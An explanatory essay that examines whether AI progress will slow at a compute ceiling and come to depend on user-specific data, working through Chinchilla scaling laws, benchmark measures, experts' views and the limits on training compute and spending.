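# Will Frontier AI Progress Slow at a Compute Ceiling and Come to Depend on User-Specific Data?

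## What the forecast claims

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by predicting, one piece at a time, what should come next. Since about 2020, developers have improved these models largely by scaling, which means building bigger ones and training them on more data with more computing power. According to one forecast, developers will reach practical limits on the computation they can put into their largest models, progress will slow, and most of the remaining improvement will come from fitting models to the files, habits and working methods of the people and organisations that use them.

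The forecast contains three predictions. Someone can accept the first, that computing power will hit limits, and still reject the other two. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how developers make a model and what happens when a person uses it.

### How a model is made and used

A model consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers that each set how strongly one simulated neuron responds to another, as Kahn explains in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (2026). Pretraining sets the values of these weights. The developer splits an enormous collection of text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Error is usually measured as the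 negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 0.25 gives an error of about 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Kahn compares this procedure, called gradient descent, to a blindfolded hiker looking for the bottom of a valley by feeling for the slope and taking small steps.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that frontier models (the most capable of their time) are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, while a person takes in about 200 million by adulthood. Even at 10 trillion, a model gets 50,000 times as much data as a person. Training on each token takes a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) roughly proportional to the model's number of weights, so doubling both the model's size and its training data requires about four times the compute.

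A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question or finish a job. Developers address this with post-training. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Kahn says the set usually contains thousands or tens of thousands of examples and the cost can run into millions of dollars. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times (hundreds to thousands, according to Patel), a checker identifies the successful attempts, and training makes those attempts more probable. Patel adds that this works only if the model already has some chance of finding the right answer, which is why developers buy so many worked examples from human experts.

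Then the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. A user's request goes into the context window, the tokens that the model can take into account at once, and the model writes its answer there token by token. A reasoning model first writes long intermediate reasoning, which uses more inference compute and often gives a better answer. None of this changes the weights. When the session ends, its contents affect later sessions only if the surrounding software saves them and puts them back into the window.

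User-specific data can therefore enter through a model's context or its weights. An accounting firm that wants a model to book invoices in the firm's own way can put last year's ledger and the house rules into the context window with each request, which is context adaptation. Or it can pay for further training on the ledger, which is weight adaptation. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the general method as refining an existing model for a specialised purpose with a much smaller, specially curated set of data. Continual learning, in which a system would keep improving from its work after release, remains a research goal.

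### Three claims

The forecast breaks down as follows.

1. The growth of pretraining compute will slow.
2. Capability gains will slow as a result.
3. Most of the remaining gains will come from user-specific data.

These claims are about the future. Training compute has continued to rise, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so a slowdown would break from the trend.

Claim 1 could be true and claim 2 false. For example, the largest pretraining runs might stop getting bigger from next year, while models keep improving at the old pace because developers put the money into reinforcement learning instead, let their models reason for longer, and find methods that get more out of the same computation.

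If those substitutes disappoint, claim 2 could be true and claim 3 still false. Each year's models would improve on their predecessors by less than before, but the improvements would come from cleaner training text, better checkers for reinforcement learning and better designs, and every customer would receive the same improved model. The accounting firm's ledger would still help, because it contains facts about the firm's clients that no general model could know, but it would help no more than it did before and would not make the model a better accountant.

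Claim 3 can also come true without a compute ceiling. If scaling keeps working, general models may become so capable that what they most often lack is knowledge of the user's situation. The usefulness of company data therefore supports claim 3, but it doesn't show whether compute growth or progress will slow.

The word "result" in the list is a claim about cause. If developers ran out of tasks that a checker can mark, gains might slow while pretraining compute kept growing, and the forecast would be right about the pace but wrong about the cause. The word "most" refers to a share, which can rise even if user data contributes no more than before. Suppose general improvements add 10 units of usefulness a year and user data adds 3, so user data supplies 23% of the gain. If general improvements drop to 2 units and user data stays at 3, its share rises to 60%, which makes claim 3 true.

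Because each claim builds on the one before it, the chance of the whole is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(all three) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2)

These probabilities are made up to show the arithmetic: 0.6 for claim 1, 0.5 for claim 2 if claim 1 holds, and 0.3 for claim 3 if both hold.

| What happens | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute keeps growing at about the old rate | 1 − 0.6 | 0.40 |
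| Compute growth slows, but capability gains do not slow as a result | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Both slow, but user data is not the main source of further gains | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| The whole forecast comes true | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.09 |

Someone more confident, who assigns 0.8 to every step, would still get only 0.51. The 0.09 is the probability of the whole forecast. Claim 3 alone could be more probable, because user data might also matter most in the cases covered by the table's top two rows. If it did in a fifth of those cases, claim 3 would have a probability of 0.23.

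### What counts as a ceiling

People use "ceiling" for at least three situations, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

A physical stop means that nobody can carry out a larger training run, because the chips or the electricity do not exist. Slower growth means that runs keep getting larger, but by smaller steps. If the compute of the largest runs had been growing fourfold a year and the rate fell to 1.5-fold (again, invented figures), compute would grow about 5-fold over four years instead of 256-fold. Poor returns means that a developer could carry out a larger run but decides that the expected improvement would not repay the cost. Cheaper chips, or customers willing to pay more, could reverse that decision later.

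Claim 1 requires only slower growth, so the compute ceiling need not be a specific number of FLOP. Either shortages or poor returns could cause the slowdown. An electricity shortage would leave open whether larger models would have been better. Poor returns, however, would mean that larger models would not have been better by enough to justify building them, which comes close to assuming claim 2.

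### How a slowdown would show up

Claim 2 requires a measure of capability, and a single benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is a poor one. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores level off even if the models keep improving. Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it* reports that the 2026 AI Index found this saturation, and also found that AI is accelerating and has not reached a plateau.

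The research organisation Epoch AI gets around the problem by combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, then chooses the values so that a model's expected score on a benchmark comes out as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on that benchmark. Because many models have scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the fit can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they share no benchmark. The zero point and the unit are conventions, so a model at 150 is not "twice as capable" as one at 75, although a ten-point difference is still meaningful.

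METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the fitted success rate is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need ten minutes. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

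On these measures, a slowdown would mean fewer ECI points gained per year or a longer doubling time for the time horizon. The horizon could keep growing during a slowdown. If its doubling time went from four months to eight, progress would be markedly slower, but models would still set new records every year. Both measures test models on tasks common to everyone, so they miss the benefit of knowing one firm's ledger, which matters for claim 3. If progress did move into user-specific data, the ECI could flatten while users' results kept improving.

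### Who holds which part

The best-known recent statement of claim 1 comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that convenes an expert panel every five years. In its third report, published on 10 November 2026, the panel concluded that scaling drove the chief advances of the past five years but is now running into data and compute constraints, and that the frontier is shifting toward reasoning and inference compute. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists all twelve takeaways. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) explains in more detail that new high-quality data is running short and that compute for frontier models costs too much. The ceiling described here comes more from poor returns than from a physical limit.

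The panel did not make claim 2. It called the pace of the past five years unprecedented and wrote that, if the pace holds, the next five should surprise people just as much. It expects the next phase to rest on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, all of which a developer can build once and sell to everybody. User-specific data appears in none of the panel's twelve takeaways. The panel's view therefore supports claim 1 but, if anything, is evidence against claim 3.

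Sara Hooker's view is closer to the full forecast. She is a former head of research at the AI company Cohere and co-founded Adaption Labs, which raised $50 million in early 2026. She told Kahn that "most labs won't quadruple the size of their model each year" because the current architecture is saturating, and that improvement will come from systems that adapt efficiently to the task at hand. She had argued earlier that well-trained small models can beat much larger ones. As Constantin notes, Hooker also sat on the AI100 panel, so her view and the panel's should not count as independent opinions.

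Hooker's bet is that systems should generate and reshape the data they need for a problem on the fly, adjust how much computation they spend to its difficulty, and learn from how people interact with them. Only the last is clearly about users. Two of the techniques she described to Kahn work when the system answers and don't change the main model's weights. In one, the system chooses among adapters, small add-on models trained separately on small datasets, based on the question. In the other, it shifts the probabilities of the candidate answers to suit the task. Her argument is mostly about adapting to tasks, which is different from adapting to users. For example, an adapter for tax law could serve every accountant in the country without being trained on anyone's ledger.

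The company's products rely more on customers' own data. AI Engineer's *AI model training and adaptive data* describes tools that let organisations shape training data, build a custom model and download its weights. These tools adapt the model's weights, although Hooker had told Kahn that she wanted to do without expensive fine-tuning. The intended customers are organisations whose language or field general models handle poorly. This is a sensible market, but the idea that most further progress will come from user data is much broader.

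Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence (SSI), described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling in a November 2025 interview with Patel. Now, he said, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers" (quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*). According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, his reason is that more compute and data no longer guarantee progress, and that models learn far less efficiently than people do. His proposed remedy is a better way of learning. Patel's chapter list for the interview includes the heading "SSI's model will learn from deployment". This is close to claim 3, but a system that learns from its work in general need not depend on any one user's data.

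Sutskever doubts the old approach, but he is still buying computing power. In 2026 the chip maker Nvidia invested in his company, and the two firms said the money would let it expand its computing capacity tenfold within a year, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*.

Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, is often cited alongside them. He argues that scaling language models will not by itself lead to human-level AI. Progress could stay fast for years even if he is right, so his view lends claim 2 little support.

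Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, takes the opposite view. "Betting against LLMs scaling at this point feels quite misguided to me," he told an audience at Stanford, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He conceded that the models still seem much worse than people at very long tasks that require a lot of judgement. Altman and Hooker both have products to sell. Transformer, which has no such stake, also finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

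It is not entirely clear what Altman means by scaling. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes the laboratories' current bet as reinforcement learning on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated environments. A company could spend many times more on that training without making its pretraining runs any larger. Altman is therefore denying claim 2, and he could do so sincerely even if claim 1 turned out to be true.

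## What more pretraining compute buys

How much a compute ceiling would slow progress depends on how much each increase in pretraining compute has contributed. Researchers can measure well how added compute changes a model's prediction error. They have a rougher idea of its effect on test scores, and very little hard data on its effect on a model's usefulness at work.

### The Chinchilla formula

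The standard measurement comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The team, at DeepMind, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (the weights described earlier) on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. It then fitted this formula to the models' final errors:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, the negative-logarithm error averaged over many tokens. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be certain which word follows "She ordered a". A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast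 they shrink as N and D grow. The sum of the two terms is the reducible loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training compute, C, is about 6ND FLOP, because training takes around six operations per parameter for each token.

A developer with a fixed budget C has to choose between a bigger model and more data. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and looking for the N with the lowest loss gives the condition

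αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, shifting a little compute from size to data would lower the data part of the reducible loss as much as it raised the size part. This condition keeps the two parts in a fixed ratio, so as compute grows, both shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, since 10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times the compute.

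The constants were somewhat wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and repeated the fit, which gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. A lead author on the 2022 paper confirmed that the original fitting software had stopped before it reached the best answer. Rounding β to 0.28 then made the fit even worse. With the corrected numbers, the compute exponent is about 0.178, so ten times the compute removes about 34% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute.

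The original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, but the team's other two methods implied about 20, the ratio it used for its 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla. The corrected constants also give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this ratio barely changes as compute grows, because α and β are nearly equal.

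Chinchilla makes a convenient starting point for an example. It has 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The corrected formula gives:

| Pretraining compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.157 | 1.974 | |
| 10 times as much | 0.104 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 100 times as much | 0.069 | 1.886 | 0.035 |
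| 1,000 times as much | 0.046 | 1.863 | 0.023 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by less than 3%, because most of the loss is E, which more compute cannot reduce.

Both sets of constants are out of date, since they describe the text and model designs of 2022. The largest model in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, so even the table's first row is an extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested such extrapolation on the same data by fitting the formula to smaller runs and predicting the loss of larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Developers have stopped following the ratio of 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on far more tokens is cheaper to run.

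### Two kinds of diminishing returns

In the table, each tenfold increase buys about two-thirds as much as the one before. Returns diminish even if the scaling law holds perfectly.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made this point in November 2024, in a comment on the economist Scott Sumner's Econlib post *the importance of diminishing returns*. Sumner had compared a language model to a student who absorbs ten good economics textbooks and then reads a hundred more, without learning anything like ten times as much. Gwern agreed, but replied that AI developers had known this from the start and used the same power laws to plan their models. A result would be news, according to *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, if it were "worse than extrapolation of the known scaling power laws".

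The ordinary kind of diminishing returns is easy to miss on a chart. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord looks at OpenAI's 2020 graphs introducing its scaling laws. Both axes are logarithmic, so although the loss falls along a straight line that looks like steady progress, every equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor.

Ord has also separated three things that people conflate when they say that pretraining has stalled: the scaling law, which relates compute to loss on unseen text of the same kind; the yearly growth in compute for developers' largest pretraining runs; and the practical value of each tenfold increase in compute. In early 2026, he thought the scaling law might well still hold without a kink. But he estimated that yearly growth had dropped from more than tenfold to less than threefold, and he thought a tenfold increase had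 become less valuable, possibly because developers had already trained on all the books and had only poorer text left to add. Overall, he estimated that pretraining contributed roughly half as much to AI progress as it had before GPT-4.

A ceiling on pretraining compute can cause a marked slowdown only if more compute is still improving models when compute growth stops. If a tenfold increase already adds little, losing it won't matter much. In that case, progress would either have slowed before the ceiling or be driven by something other than pretraining compute.

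### From loss to test scores

On a multiple-choice question, a slightly lower loss can be enough to move the correct answer from second place to first. Models with the same pretraining loss tend to do equally well on tests, even if one is larger and the other saw more data, according to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), which nevertheless calls the relationship "far from absolute". In the best case, a simple curve links the two:

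y = a·e^(cx) + b

where y is the test score, x is the perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) and a, b and c are constants fitted for each test. If a test follows such a curve, a developer can predict a large model's score from small ones. Many tests don't.

Small improvements in prediction can make a model much better at long tasks. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the model gets each step wrong 5% of the time, and one mistake ruins the job. The model then succeeds 36% of the time. Suppose also that ten times the compute removes 30% of these mistakes, though nobody has shown that mistakes fall at the same rate as the loss. Success rises to 49%, and to 61% after another tenfold increase. The length of job that the model completes half the time goes from about 13.5 steps to 19.5 and then 28, growing by over 40% each time. So each tenfold increase in compute can lower the loss by less than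 the previous one did and still add as many steps or more to the jobs the model can complete.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, skipped the loss and related compute directly to scores. They collected results for about 5,000 openly downloadable models and tested about 2,400 more themselves, on six benchmarks. Different teams had post-trained these models in different ways, so scores varied widely even at the same pretraining compute. The researchers therefore estimated a boundary, the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute do not exceed, and fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

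q(z) = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest score, y₀ + H is the highest, and a and b set the position and steepness of the rise. At 10^24 FLOP, the attainable score was 56% on MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects), 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science) and 54% on the hardest level of MATH (competition problems).

To see whether better methods were moving the boundary, the team divided the leaderboard's models into four periods ending in March 2025. It fitted the curve on one period and counted how many models from the next scored above it. If nothing had changed, about 2% should have done so. On MMLU-Pro, GPQA and two sets of reasoning problems, the share was within two percentage points of that. In mathematics, more of the newer models scored above the curve than expected, and the same was true to a lesser extent on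 a test of following instructions. The old boundary also mostly held for the additional models, some as recent as March 2026, with the main exceptions again in mathematics.

This is some of the better evidence for the forecast's second claim, at least on the four stable tests. On those tests, a new model could reach about the same score as an older one with the same pretraining compute, so scores would probably stall if compute stopped growing. Mathematics is evidence against the claim, since attainable scores kept rising at the same compute. Post-training probably explains much of the difference. Models with only pretraining scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics. Still, the mathematics boundary rose mainly among models with a lot of pretraining compute, so better methods supplemented compute more than they replaced it.

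Most of the periods are only three months long, which is a short time over which to test stability, although the newer models provide a harder test. Nearly all the models are open, and the team compared periods only over ranges of compute that both covered. We can't tell from these results how a model from a training run ten times larger than any so far would score.

### The claim that ten times the compute buys one or two points

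*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) gives a much more pessimistic estimate for MMLU-Pro, one of the tests in the previous study. It argues that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only about 1 to 2 percentage points.

A score capped at 100% must eventually show the saturation described earlier. If every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7, a model that starts at 50% goes to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 1, although the odds improve by the same factor each time.

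Shukla's curve is based on only two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10^25, and it levels off near 95% because Shukla chose a curve of that shape. The essay also takes 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues as the exponent for compute, but in their formula 0.34 is the exponent for model size, and the exponent for compute is about 0.154. With 0.34, ten times the compute would remove 54% of the reducible loss instead of 30%, so the curve reaches its limit too soon.

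The essay's figures also disagree with each other. It gives the return on a tenfold increase in compute as about 12 points at 10^25 FLOP, 3 points at 10^26 and less than 1 beyond 10^27, so "1 to 2 points" fits only a narrow part of the curve. If a model at 90% is gaining at a rate of 12 points per tenfold increase, and that rate falls by a factor of 3.6 with each tenfold increase, the model has about nine points left to gain, which would put the limit near 99%.

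The essay also contains the forecast's whole argument in a few pages. Shukla writes that scaling has hit a wall, so AI companies should learn from their users and build profiles of them. But Shukla also recommends longer reasoning, more efficient architectures and better post-training. These would improve the model for everyone, and Shukla gives no reason to expect less from them than from user profiles.

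### Small models that beat larger ones

Sara Hooker, the former Cohere research head, bases her doubts instead on public leaderboards, where small models keep overtaking older models many times their size. In a 2025 work that Zhang and colleagues discuss, she argues that the link between scale and capability is becoming less predictable and that bigger models are not reliably better.

Zhang and colleagues checked for Hooker's pattern in their own data by marking every model with more than 13 billion parameters that scored below the best smaller model released up to that date. The pattern was strong in mathematics. By the end of the period, the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach about 94% on the hardest MATH problems, up from 3% at the start. On MMLU-Pro, they rose from 15% to only 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead, plausibly because a model has to store facts in its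 weights and a small model has less room for them.

Even in mathematics, though, larger models still did better. At the end of the period, the estimated effect of size on the odds of a correct answer was larger in mathematics than on MMLU-Pro (0.76 against 0.47, in the units of the fit). If those units use natural logarithms, doubling the size of a 13-billion-parameter model would add about 2 points in mathematics and 8 on MMLU-Pro. The gain in mathematics is smaller because the model already scores 94% there and has few points left to gain.

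A more basic objection is that when a new small model beats an old large one, both size and method have changed, so the comparison doesn't show what more compute would do for either model. Chinchilla is an early example. It was a quarter of the size of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and scored 67.6% on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, against Gopher's 60.0%. Both models used the same amount of training compute, but DeepMind used it more effectively for Chinchilla by training a smaller model on more data.

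A small model may have used more compute than the large one it beats. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times what Gopher took with 280 billion parameters. Methods have also improved a lot since Gopher. In small experiments, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that training on 2025 datasets took one-twelfth as much compute as training on 2019 datasets to reach the same test performance, and that better model recipes cut compute by a further factor of 3.7.

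Testing whether more compute still helps requires keeping the method fixed and changing only the compute. The AI company Magic did roughly this in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It trained four models with its current recipe at about 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP and measured their loss on private code in bits per byte, a unit that allows comparison between models that split text into different tokens. The loss fell from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194. The third model matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model trained with about 48 times as much compute. So the better method lowered the loss at every level of compute, and adding compute with that method lowered it further.

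The last step in Magic's series was small, however. A power law fitted to the first three results predicts an improvement of about 0.017, but the company got 0.008. Its results on research papers and mathematics show a similar drop. This could be a shortfall in Gwern's sense, or the runs may not have been exactly ten times apart, since their labels give only rough sizes. Magic is also describing its own product. I would not base a forecast on one data point, but it is the kind of result to look for.

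Hooker's evidence gives good reason to doubt that bigger models are always worth the money, but it supports the forecast only in part. If better methods let small models overtake large ones, progress can continue after compute stops growing, which makes the second claim less likely. Zhang and colleagues found much less of this effect on their four stable tests than Patel and Han's savings would suggest. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different years and very different scales, with Patel and Han's largest runs at only 10^19 FLOP.

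### GPT-4.5 and what came after

Late in 2024, several reports suggested that large pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. A Bloomberg article quoted by Econlib said that a new OpenAI model, known internally as Orion, had missed the company's targets and done poorly on unfamiliar coding questions. Bloomberg also reported that three leading companies were seeing diminishing returns. That December, Ilya Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that the pretraining era was ending because developers had run out of internet text, as the podcaster Dean Ball recounted in Lee's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*.

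Gwern pointed out at the time that "disappointing" could mean many things. The training run might have broken down. The model might have predicted text worse than the scaling law implied, or predicted it well but done badly on benchmarks, or done well on benchmarks but left users unimpressed. Or the run might have been too small. Earlier leaps in the GPT series had taken about 100 times more compute, so modest gains from a tenfold increase would be no surprise. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a tenfold increase in compute removes 34% of the reducible loss and a hundredfold increase removes 56%.

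OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that it was widely seen as a disappointment, and that Epoch analyst Josh You believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5, released that summer, was the first new GPT generation to use less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Transformer attributes this to a chip shortage and the arrival of reasoning models, which for a while offered comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI, insisted that pretraining wasn't dead and would matter again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

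OpenAI published much better evidence on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the losses of the company's base models (the models before post-training) on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

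The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, whose loss was close to that of the much later GPT-5.5. GPT-4.5 was widely seen as a disappointment, yet it was a better predictor than the GPT-5 models that replaced it. This fits Ord's distinction, since the extra compute lowered the loss but the improvement had too little practical value to justify the cost. It also means that most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and longer reasoning, so capabilities can keep improving during a long pause in pretraining gains.

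The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and fell steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, credits "big bets across pre-training" along with reinforcement learning and alignment. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that the company trained the model on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Microsoft then tested its MAI-2 base model on the same code and got 0.819, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Given these numbers, the claim that pretraining hit a wall in 2024 looks wrong.

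The effect of the steep fall in loss in 2026 on capabilities is harder to judge. OpenAI says that its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76. thezvi accepts this account but doubts that it shows cause and effect, because everything else about the models was improving at the same time. Google DeepMind researchers have objected that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI concedes that longer reasoning drastically improves a model's abilities without lowering this loss.

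Ord worries that the chart's shape is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and if the company did not correct for this, the flat stretch could partly be an illusion. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can stay level while the model improves.

The larger difficulty is that OpenAI doesn't know the lowest loss possible on its code. If that floor is 0.5, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the reducible loss, which would take about 13 times the compute under the corrected Chinchilla exponent. If the floor is 0.65, the same fall removed 58% and would take about 125 times the compute. Both floors are hypothetical, and an exponent from 2022 web text may not suit code. The chart also plots the loss against time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the data but would like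 to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

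## What limits the growth of training compute

The compute in a training run is the product of four factors:

C = n × s × u × t

Here n is the number of chips, s is the top speed of each chip in FLOP per second, u is utilisation (the share of that speed the run achieves) and t is the length of the run in seconds. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) gives typical values for the frontier models of 2024: 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 10^15 FLOP per second each, 40% utilisation and three and a half months. Their product is a little under 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

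Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Part of that growth came from longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimated that compute grew 4.8-fold a year and run length about 1.4-fold. If every run had lasted exactly a year, compute would still have grown 3.2-fold a year, through more chips, faster chips and any gains in utilisation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips in them grew 1.6-fold a year, according to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, so speed per chip must have grown by about the same factor.

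These rates are not quite consistent, since multiplying 2.5 by 1.4 gives 3.5, well short of 4.8. Rising utilisation can't make up the difference for long, because a run at 40% can improve at most 2.5-fold. More likely, the estimates disagree because they come from small and different sets of models and machines. The fivefold figure is also an average since 2020, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there is little data on closed models after early 2025. Growth may already have slowed, as Toby Ord believes it has for pretraining.

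Most limits on these factors slow growth without stopping it. Money, electricity, chip production and construction time determine how fast developers can add chips. A maximum run length would end the 1.4-fold growth from longer runs but not the growth from the other factors. Growth could stop outright only if developers or governments decided to stop it, or if training runs became tens of thousands of times larger than today's and reached a physical limit on how fast chips can exchange data.

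### Four hundred times larger

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, given limits on power, chips and data and the unavoidable delays inside the hardware. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be about 400 times larger, and reaching that size would take log(400)/log(g) years if compute grows by a factor of g each year.

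| Yearly growth | What would produce it | Years to 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | The trend since 2020 continues | 3.7 |
| 3.2-fold | Hardware keeps its pace, but runs stop getting longer | 5.2 |
| 2.5-fold | Training runs grow in step with chip sales | 6.5 |
| 1.5-fold | Spending stays flat and only the chips improve | 14.8 |

Counting from Grok 4's release in mid-2025, training compute would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in early 2029 if it grew fivefold a year, and in 2040 if it grew 1.5-fold a year. If Epoch's estimate is about right, fivefold growth can't quite continue to the end of the decade.

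Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* later argued that existing trends in compute, investment, hardware and energy could feasibly continue to 2030. It names investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. "Feasible" here means that suppliers could deliver the equipment if someone pays for it.

### Money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, most of it on chips and data centres.

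The companies' capital spending is growing faster than their income. Epoch AI compared the capital spending of these four companies and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. Since 2023, spending had grown about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. Spending was expected to overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 for the group, in early 2027 for Alphabet (Google's parent company) and later that year for Meta. Alphabet and Meta both reached that point sooner. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, whereas a year earlier they had spent $36.4 billion less, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% after its results, but its finance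 chief still expects spending to rise significantly in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026).

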